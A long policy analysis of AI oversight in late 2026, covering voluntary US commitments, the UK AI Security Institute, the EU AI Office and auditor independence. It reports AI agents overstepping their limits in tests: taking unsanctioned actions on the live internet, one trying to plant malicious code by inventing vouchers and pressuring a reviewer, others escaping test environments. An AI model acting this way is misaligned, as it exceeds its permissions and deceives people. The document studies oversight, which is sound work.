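The paper gives two different averages for protecting model weights, 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results section. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which the paper lists among 11 companies that scored zero but which has full marks in the detailed table. The paper also describes Anthropic as the only company with evidence of an insider programme, so 17 per cent is probably the intended figure. Removing Palantir's three disputed points would leave the overall average at 53 per cent.

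All these scores describe what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, and a company could have kept a promise without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reports. Companies also have good reasons not to reveal exactly how they protect the weights from thieves, although Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company had disclosed something on each question about weights.

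Some of the points were very easy to get. Eight companies received full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound because they made no models that produce either. Leaving those marks out lowers the average to about 50 per cent. All 16 companies got a point for joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute and another for describing what their models could do, which they presumably wanted to do anyway for marketing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing private information with the government, because they had signed testing agreements.

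Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent and the other companies 41. Membership itself earned points on two questions, but that accounts for at most 7 points of the gap. The members were also the largest developers and their close rivals, with more staff to write public documents. The study can't show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour, because it has no scores from before 2023. A similar lack of baseline data made the EPA's voluntary programmes hard to judge.

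Companies tended to rate themselves more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited a programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but did not say whether it covered the company's AI systems.

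The Seoul commitments of 2024 look easier to score, since each signatory promised to publish a safety framework and anyone can see whether it has. METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, counted 12 companies with such policies in 2025, fewer than the 16 that originally signed. But counting documents is a weaker test than the 30 questions. A company gets credit for publishing a framework even if its thresholds are vague, or if the company doesn't follow it or later drops it.

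### When a company rewrites its own promise

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had earned it the point for an insider programme. The policy links Anthropic's safeguards to its models' abilities. In an earlier version, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in the new version, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

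The company argued that a developer that stops alone makes nobody safer, because it only hands the lead to others, who may be less careful. This argument is reasonable, and a company that no longer intends to keep a promise should withdraw it openly. But a promise to pause matters most when a rival is close behind, because that is when a developer has the most to lose by pausing. Every leading developer could make the same argument about the others, and then none of them would pause.

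Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to stay below a risk threshold, with no exception for a company with a close rival. But each company sets its own threshold and may revise its approach. An overseer would therefore struggle to call Anthropic's new policy a breach unless Anthropic went ahead with a model that exceeded its threshold, and even then the company might have moved the threshold first.

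Suppose a developer has promised to pause if a model completes more than 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. Its next model completes 30 per cent. Instead of pausing, the developer raises the limit to 40 per cent and publishes the new policy a day before the test result. An overseer will find a broken promise if it applies the policy in force when testing began, but not if it applies the latest version. None of the voluntary American commitments specifies which version to use.

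An overseer can check a company more reliably against a text that the company can't edit alone, such as the Seoul commitments or the Accord. It can also check a company's claims about its current practices. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a company that claimed to have an insider programme when it had none would be taking a legal risk. This gives companies a reason to be truthful, but also to promise less.

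### The Accord, layer by layer

None of the Accord's six signatories can rewrite it alone, but each controls almost everything the Accord requires. The Accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", has four layers, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes almost in full. The Accord does not specify who pays for any of them.

| Layer | Who appoints it | Who receives its reports | Main thing left undefined |
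|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company | The board committee | What result should stop training or a release |
| Internal checking team | The company | The board committee | Who can overrule the team |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | The company | The board committee | What standard to apply, and what access to expect |
| Board committee | The company's board | Nobody outside the company | What makes a director independent |

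The internal controls must monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developer wants, during both training and deployment. Covering training is a strength, because a model can break into someone's computer before any customer has used the model. But the clause only requires monitoring, so a company could record that a model had become very good at designing chemical weapons and carry on without breaking the clause.

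Companies must also ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The White House statement on its December meeting with the companies, as CNA quotes it, refers to "unexpected ways" instead. If a model broke out of its test environment in 5 of 100 trials, its developer should expect another break-out, even without intending one. On a strict reading, that break-out would violate the September wording but not the December wording.

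Each company must "empower" its internal checking team. Companies made the same promise about their trust and safety teams in 2023, but only Google and Inflection passed Wang and colleagues' test, which required a company to name such a team and document that it had adequate resources or real authority. An overseer could ask the Accord's signatories for the same evidence, preferably with an example of a release that the team had delayed. The Boeing employees who represented the FAA had formal authority, but many of them still reported undue pressure.

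Under the December agreement to "hire" an outside auditor, the company being audited is the auditor's client and can presumably choose a different auditor the following year.

The board committee matters more than any other layer because everyone else reports to it. Independence might mean that its directors are not employees, that they own no shares, or that the chief executive can't remove them. The last condition would be hard to meet at Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes. The December statement also assigns the committee to review the company's compliance with the Accord, so a company's own directors will judge whether it has kept its promises to the president.

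Still, a report to the board can have consequences outside the company. Directors who have read a written warning can't easily claim ignorance after an accident, and lawyers suing the company could demand to see it. Crowell & Moring observe that private plaintiffs, state attorneys general and federal regulators are already investigating alleged harms from AI more aggressively. The legal risk gives directors a reason to act on bad findings, but it may also lead the company to ask for an audit that avoids putting them in writing.

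### Jay Clayton's task force

In early October, nothing the government had released gave the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force, a role in enforcing the pledge, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

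The Super Intelligence Force took on more oversight work at its first official meeting, on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a working group on the Accord led by Clayton and Sean Cairncross, who had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. Another of the Force's leaders, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not accept late reports, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility".

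The warning did not include a penalty, and according to a White House account, the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. But the Force's leaders have powers in their other jobs. Andrew Ferguson, for example, chairs the FTC. The Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic in June also showed that the government could stop a launch. A company might therefore take a call from Clayton seriously, even though the Accord gives him no authority over it. But outsiders would find it hard to learn about such a call or check whether every company received the same treatment.

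Clayton's comparisons raise some doubts about how strict he intends to be. He told CNBC that the country had promoted "both aviation and safety at the same time" and would do the same with AI, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's mandate in 1996 because of concern that it conflicted with safety. He has also pointed to finance, where regulators worked out risk models with the industry. Under one such arrangement, a voluntary programme, the Securities and Exchange Commission supervised the largest investment banks and let them use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. The commission ended the programme in September 2008, after the collapse of Lehman Brothers, and its chairman, Christopher Cox, whose post Clayton later held, concluded that "voluntary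 regulation does not work".

He may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have such an organisation, but the law generally requires them to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. An AI version without compulsory membership or government supervision would be more like Responsible Care.

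Trump also expected the companies to watch one another. "They're going to be policing each other," he said (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The nuclear industry's institute shows that this can work, but AI companies have less reason to protect a competitor from its own mistakes. Crowell & Moring warn that the signatories' promise to meet regularly and set standards may also raise antitrust concerns, and note that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to say as little as possible at those meetings.

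### The dates set in December

On 16 October Clayton said that the Force had set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the Accord, as RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reported. The first public dates followed on 3 December. CNA carried a wire report of the White House statement, which contains the following:

- By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
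- By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance.

These dates are much better than none, because anyone can ask a company on New Year's Day who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. The wording is weakest for the board committee, the only layer that receives everyone else's reports. The companies must also hire auditors at least a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor who starts promptly will have to help write the standards, wait for them, or check the controls against whatever the company already had. Helping to write the standards would make it harder for the auditor to criticise them later.

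The committee that meets in January may have little to review, because an auditor who signs a contract on 31 December could hardly report on more than a month's work. A meeting held on time would show that the committee existed, but the number of such meetings would be a poor measure of safety.

It is also unclear who will follow up. The Force has 120 days to examine AI's risks and recommend what the government should do. Counted from its first meeting, the 120 days end on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last of the December dates. The president could easily extend its work or give the job to someone else, but the Accord doesn't name a successor.

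Besides setting dates, the December statement was meant to reassure the public. In it, officials and companies together repeated the government's assessment that recent cryptographic discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may be correct, but a task force that joins companies in reassuring the public will find it more awkward to contradict them later, even if no company asked for the reassurance.

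### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised closer checking. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company rather than testing a finished model from a distance. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The Accord followed about two weeks later and asks for an "auditor or evaluator", so both companies could probably use their embedded evaluators to satisfy it.

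An embedded evaluator can solve some of CAISI's problems. A testing centre with two days' access may miss a rare failure, whereas someone who is there for months can read training records, see how staff use a model in-house, and notice if a test that might have raised concerns was never run. It is also harder for a company to prepare for an evaluator who is always there than for a short visit.

However, the company can limit access in ways that sound reasonable and may be justified in a particular case. It might exclude a project to protect trade secrets, withhold an incident report while its lawyers work on it, or keep evaluators away from its newest model until security staff have cleared them. An evaluator would need to know in advance who decides on restrictions, how long they can last, and whether the public will be told about them.

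The evaluator's freedom to speak may matter even more than access. The 737 MAX showed that people with excellent access may still not pass on what they learn. An evaluator who may inspect everything but needs the company's approval to publish could be just as silent. Working beside the same people every day also creates the social ties that Kwak described in bank supervision. A contract that the company can cancel at short notice would make these problems worse, because the evaluator could lose the job over an unwelcome report.

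### Is a quick promise better than a slow law?

Supporters of the Accord can point to its speed. The companies signed on 29 September and are to have auditors by the end of the year. Congress had passed no comparable law in the three years after the first White House commitments. If models are improving fast, an imperfect check this winter could prevent more harm than a good one in 2029. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start" and something "that the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

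They also argue that a voluntary step can help bring about a compulsory one. The Accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and the companies promise to carry them out whether or not the law requires it. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress, includes many of the same principles, including independent third-party evaluation. A company that has already hired an auditor would lose less from a law that requires one, and legislators could learn from the first audits what such a law should contain.

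This could happen, but the 2023 signatories also expected their commitments to last only until regulation replaced them. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista, and the Force warns against overregulation in its charter. Yew and Judge argue that safety research can make a law seem unnecessary, and a voluntary scheme can do the same. One way to judge the signatories' intentions would be to ask each whether it supports the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent evaluation, and if not, what it would change.

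The Accord's value as a model for legislation will depend heavily on what the companies publish. If the January standards and the auditors' main findings are public, Congress can compare six versions and adopt the best. The passages CNA quotes from the December statement require companies to announce a process but contain no promise to publish the standards or findings.

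## Have the British and European overseers kept to their goals?

Outside the United States, two public bodies oversee the same developers with different powers. Britain's AI Security Institute has money and skilled staff but can't compel a company to do anything. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and fine the developer, though it has had those powers only since 2 August 2026. If a lack of legal powers were the main cause of goal drift, the British institute should have drifted further.

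### What the institute lost with the word "safety"

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new body a mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. Its early tests were to cover misuse by criminals and attackers, effects on society such as biased answers and discrimination, weaknesses in safeguards, and loss of human control. The government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised work on "all the risks", including bias and misinformation.

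In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would concentrate on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also said its work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, said he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had cut bias from the AI institute's scope.

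Most of the original scope survived. A ministerial statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), still warned of risks "from the models themselves". The AI Security Institute continues to list research on how AI could influence people's views, and Google DeepMind (2025) agreed to work with the institute to study the social and emotional effects of AI. Kyle's promise was therefore nearly true for most of the researchers, but it was false for anyone who had relied on the institute to test models for discrimination.

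This was fairly open political redirection. Kyle announced the change in a speech and explained the new name in a letter to the chair of the parliamentary committee that covers technology (Kyle, 2025). The government announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day, which looks bad, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic or any other developer asked for the change. It is also unclear whether developers gained much, since a report that a model helps people make weapons could harm its developer more than a report that the model gives biased answers.

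### Models on loan

The institute had about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times story carried by The Indian Express. The government promised another £120 million in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute can therefore blame a shortage of money much less plausibly than CAISI can.

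Funding doesn't give the institute access to unreleased models, however. Under the 2023 paper, the institute was neither a regulator nor responsible for release decisions, and techUK (2024), a trade body, reassured its members that developers would still make those decisions. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

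Companies have nevertheless given the AI Security Institute a great deal of access. The institute acknowledged that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it unpublished tools and details of their safeguards. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing.

The UK government also wants other things from these companies. Its *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* proposes sharing technical information with the institute, and says it is voluntary and not legally binding. Its *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* gives British scientists priority access to the company's research tools, and the next section covers security testing. A minister reading a harsh draft report on a Google model could worry about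 losing both the access and the testing.

Burnham's reorganisation in the summer of 2026 brought the institute closer to people with that worry. It moved the institute into the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*). In September the institute's vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, which is meant to promote growth (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The arrangement somewhat resembles the Atomic Energy Commission's double mandate, although it also gives the institute a short route for its warnings to reach the prime minister.

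### Nineteen actions on the live internet

If the AI Security Institute were captured, it would probably avoid publishing results that embarrass the companies it depends on. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, is the best test of this so far.

The institute had given AI agents a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models. To measure the models' full ability, it let them use the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the tests within an hour and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to vouch for the code and pressured the volunteer who had to approve the change, but the volunteer refused.

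The institute named the models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. The actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the gap is less informative than it looks because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

The institute also published its own mistakes. Staff had set up some runs so badly that solving the task within the rules appeared impossible to the agent. Nobody was monitoring the runs live, and managers had not reconsidered open internet access as models improved. An agency concerned mainly with its reputation would have had good reason to omit these mistakes, so the report is evidence against bureaucratic drift as well as capture.

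This evidence is weaker than it might have been. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had broken into three companies' systems during tests, so another bad story about them did the company less harm. Strangers on GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, had also seen the agent's work and might have made it public. The institute stressed that no customer could buy the models in the form it had tested. That was a fair point, and also one the developers would have wanted readers to know.

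The institute's other publications in 2026 varied in how unwelcome they were to AI companies. It published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, but Anthropic was itself publicly warning that Mythos was dangerous, so independent confirmation did it little harm. Findings about failed safeguards are a better test of whether the institute will disclose what companies would rather keep quiet. Its staff told the New York Times that they had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, and had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

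The institute's directors went further on 30 November. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The letter criticises the industry as a whole rather than any particular company, and the prime minister had asked the institute to publish it. It shows that the institute could give a frank warning when the head of government wanted one.

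All this makes strong capture unlikely. Milder influence is harder to rule out, because the government has not published the detailed terms on which developers hand over models. As with CAISI's agreements, outsiders don't know how much testing time a company must allow or whether it may review a draft report. They also don't know how many reports the institute has kept private. Five critical publications would be stronger evidence against capture if the institute had written six reports than if it had written sixty.

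### A thousand people draft a code

In Europe, much of the influence came before there was anything to enforce. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" but contains little detail on how. The Code of Practice was meant to supply that detail. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the work as chairs and vice-chairs. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments joined four working groups, which commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025.

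The companies that would have to follow the Code also had separate workshops with the chairs. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that this gave large technology companies privileged access, while other participants had to compete for attention in crowded online meetings. Legislators had accepted some of this imbalance before the drafting began, since the Act says that the AI Office may invite model providers to help draw up a code and that civil society and others may support the process.

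Comparing versions of the texts is a better test of capture than looking at the guest lists. If companies captured the drafting, the provisions they disliked should have become weaker from one version to the next.

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final version, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risks that every signatory must assess | Six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Four: cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear risks; loss of control; harmful manipulation. Threats to fundamental rights become optional | The same four, plus a duty to look for further systemic risks, including to fundamental rights |
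| Outside evaluation | Independent expert assessment where appropriate | Outside assessment before release, with exceptions | Outside evaluation of the model, unless it is similar to a model already shown to be safe, or an early search finds no qualified evaluator |

The list of risks became shorter, and the third draft drew the loudest protest. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission that the draft narrowed a law they had already agreed on. The chairs defended the shorter list by citing the Act's definition of a systemic risk, which must be specific to the high-impact abilities of advanced models. Discrimination does not fit that definition, on their reading, because small models can discriminate as much as large ones. This argument is reasonable, but the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination when it describes systemic risks,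 which supports the legislators' objection. The final version partly accommodated them.

Automated AI research was also removed from the list of risks and became one of the abilities a company should consider when assessing the remaining risks. Sixteen months after the final text appeared, automated AI research was the British institute's main worry.

The rule on outside evaluation, by contrast, became stronger during the drafting. Google and other developers objected that compulsory outside testing went beyond the Act, which requires evaluations but does not plainly require an outsider to do them. They were probably right about the law, but they lost most of the argument. The rule began as assessment "where appropriate" and ended as a default requirement with two exceptions. The exceptions matter because a company initially decides for itself whether its new model resembles an old one. The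 final wording also covers only tests of the model, not the whole risk assessment. Even so, a captured process would have been unlikely to produce a firmer rule on the point that large developers disliked.

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. About 26 companies, including most of the leading American developers, had signed by early August. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and that its measures went far beyond the Act.

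### The AI Office starts asking questions

The AI Office had 36 people in the unit that evaluates models when its enforcement powers began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It could also call on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

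The AI Office used its new powers within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mätzler's law firm represents developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, a Saturday, which seems less likely. In one set of requests, the office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on sale. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed away from informal talks with the office. A company that ignores such a request, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

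On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were responsible and what had happened in Europe. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the companies had been reporting incidents, but that Brussels lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She attributed part of the problem to developers not always knowing what their own agents are doing, which limits what a legal duty to report can reveal.

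The office is trying to rely less on what companies tell it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that in September the Commission was building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself. A July regulation, which the law firm Sorainen summarises, sets out how the Commission may obtain access to a model for such tests.

Whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing is a more difficult matter. Some lawyers think it applies only to models on the market. A Commission official conceded that the office would not apply the rules during tests, but argued that they do apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If a court disagrees, the office could lose the formal basis for questioning companies about the very incidents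 that worry it most. (The article calls the questions an investigation, but what it describes are requests for information, which come earlier.)

Virkkunen also told reporters in Lisbon that the AI Act requires outside testing of very capable models. Only the Code, which is optional, states that duty clearly. Her reading is stricter than the legislators' wording, and a company that had not signed the Code could contest it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) also interprets the Code. It deals entirely with one commitment, on who inside a company answers for risk, and turns it into a checklist.

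### The delay in the Omnibus

Legislators postponed the Act's strict requirements for high-risk systems while another part of the Act was coming into force. High-risk systems are AI products whose errors can seriously harm people, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Their developers were originally due to comply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. The Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

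The official reason was that European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for writing the technical standards. Companies need these standards to know what the law requires of them. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found in 2025 that more than half of the members it could identify on the main standards committee worked for companies or consultancies. That gave industry an opportunity to slow the work, but the group did not show that anybody had done so, and writing standards for a new technology is slow in any case.

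The evidence that industry lobbied for the delay itself is better. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first, then proposed a delay in November. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the industry's intention is clear and the order of events is consistent with capture. But several national governments had also asked for more time, and enforcing rules without standards might have served nobody well. Elected legislators then voted publicly for the delay. The delay looks most like political redirection that industry strongly encouraged.

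Although the Omnibus weakened parts of the law, it also gave the AI Office authority over many products that developers build on their own models, and it banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover.

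### Did legal powers prevent drift?

Discrimination is the best example of how much difference the law made. The British government dropped bias from its institute's work in February 2025, and the EU's drafters moved discrimination to an optional list the following month. The subject lost priority in both places, although the British institute had no legal powers and the EU's overseer was about to receive them.

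Nobody in Britain could make the minister reconsider, but European legislators had a statute to invoke, and the final Code restored part of what the third draft had removed. The AI Act therefore seems to have limited this drift without preventing it. The Omnibus then widened the gap by delaying the rules for high-risk systems by 16 months. Leaving discrimination out of the Code could be defended on the ground that those rules would deal with biased hiring and lending software. Ordinary discrimination and data protection laws still apply, but the AI Act's own protections have been postponed, although no single decision abolished them.

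The law has also moved much of the argument to places that fewer people watch. A developer can't end the AI Office's questions by withdrawing voluntary cooperation, as it could with the British institute, but it can still try to influence a code's wording, a technical standard or a starting date. This work suits organisations that can pay experts to attend meetings for years. However, Europe's drafts are public, so outsiders can compare them line by line, which they can't do with the institute's unpublished reports.

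Four months of enforcement show that the AI Office will use its powers to question large developers and that they answer, but not whether it will punish one. By early December it had announced no fine under the model rules, but a timid regulator and a careful one would have the same record at this stage. The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms, suggests a long wait. It had fined only three firms, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, after supervising those companies since April 2023 and opening more than a dozen cases. Models that were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply, so the office can't yet hold every model to the full rules.

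## What keeps an overseer to its stated goal?

Legal powers slowed drift in Europe but did not stop it, so a government that wants its overseer to keep to its stated goal also needs other safeguards. Most proposed safeguards are decades old, and researchers have tested few of them properly. The best evidence concerns who chooses and pays the person doing the checking.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

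Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory picked and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees (480 dollars) on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost closer to 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably skipping many of the measurements.

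Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. The trial covered 473 plants and ran for two years. For about half of the plants, which the researchers picked by lot, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the findings.
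- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat checks.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Those auditors reported only 7 per cent of airborne particle readings above the legal limit, while repeat checks found 59 per cent above it. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of their readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new arrangement cut such false readings by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors.

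Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. They had good reason to, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations and had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the trial. This result is less secure than the one on honesty, because the share of readings within the limit barely changed and a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average drop. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

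The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but something else could have changed that year. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes reinforce one another. Higher pay would do little, for example, if the plant could still replace an auditor who found too much.

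### What honesty costs an auditor

Suppose an auditor has a contract worth 4 million dollars with an AI developer, and an adverse report cuts the chance of renewal by 40 percentage points. Honesty then costs the auditor 0.4 × 4 million = 1.6 million dollars on average. If the penalty for a false report is 5 million, honesty pays when

share of false reports that checks catch × 5 million ≥ 1.6 million,

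so the checks must catch at least 32 per cent of false reports.

Repeating a fifth of the audits, as in Gujarat, would not be enough, even if the repeat checks never missed anything. The penalty would have to rise to 8 million, or to 16 million if the checks noticed only half of the false reports they examined. Many small audit firms could not pay that. But if somebody other than the developer assigns the auditor, an adverse report no longer affects the chance of renewal. The 1.6 million disappears, and even a modest penalty is enough. (The example ignores pride and reputation, which would make many auditors honest at a loss.)

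Copying the Gujarat system for frontier models would be harder than this suggests. The Accord has six signatories, so repeating a fifth of their yearly audits would mean about one check a year. Repeating some of the tests inside every audit would be better. Even then, two honest teams can get different results when a model misbehaves only once in a hundred attempts, so a penalty should depend on a pattern across many tests. Few people have the skills for this work, and a developer would have to open its most secret systems to outsiders it had not chosen.

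### What the new state laws require

No current or forthcoming US state AI law uses random assignment, but Illinois requires audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It closely follows the definitions and structure of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out that neither of those laws requires a yearly outside audit. California added two laws about auditors in September.

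| Law | Who must have an audit | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million, every year from 2028 | The developer | The developer sees all of it; the public, the state's emergency agency and the attorney general get a redacted copy |
| California SB 813 | Nobody; the state designates qualified verifiers | A company that wants an assessment | No general duty to publish it; verifiers report to the state on their methods and funding |
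| California AB 1405 | Nobody; the state keeps a register of auditors | The company, in earlier versions of the bill | The company, in a 2025 version |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Nobody | No auditor required | No audit report required |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the results. These rules are sensible, as Gujarat's were, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year, so the expected loss of 1.6 million in the example would remain. The Act fines developers up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. It sets no fine for an auditor who writes a false report, although an auditor might still fear a fraud case or a ruined reputation. It also does not provide for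 anyone to repeat the auditor's tests.

The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, which include following the safety framework that the developer wrote for itself. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore raise a risk threshold up to 30 days before explaining why.

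The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. However, the developer may require auditors to read the documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect model weights and trade secrets, but they would also make it hard for a second team to check the first team's work. By contrast, an earlier text of AB 1405, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, required auditors to keep the documents supporting their results for at least ten years.

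The state's officials see little more than the public does. The developer decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe what it redacted and why, as far as those concerns allow. The audit provisions give an official who suspects that a redaction hides a bad finding no simple way to read the passage.

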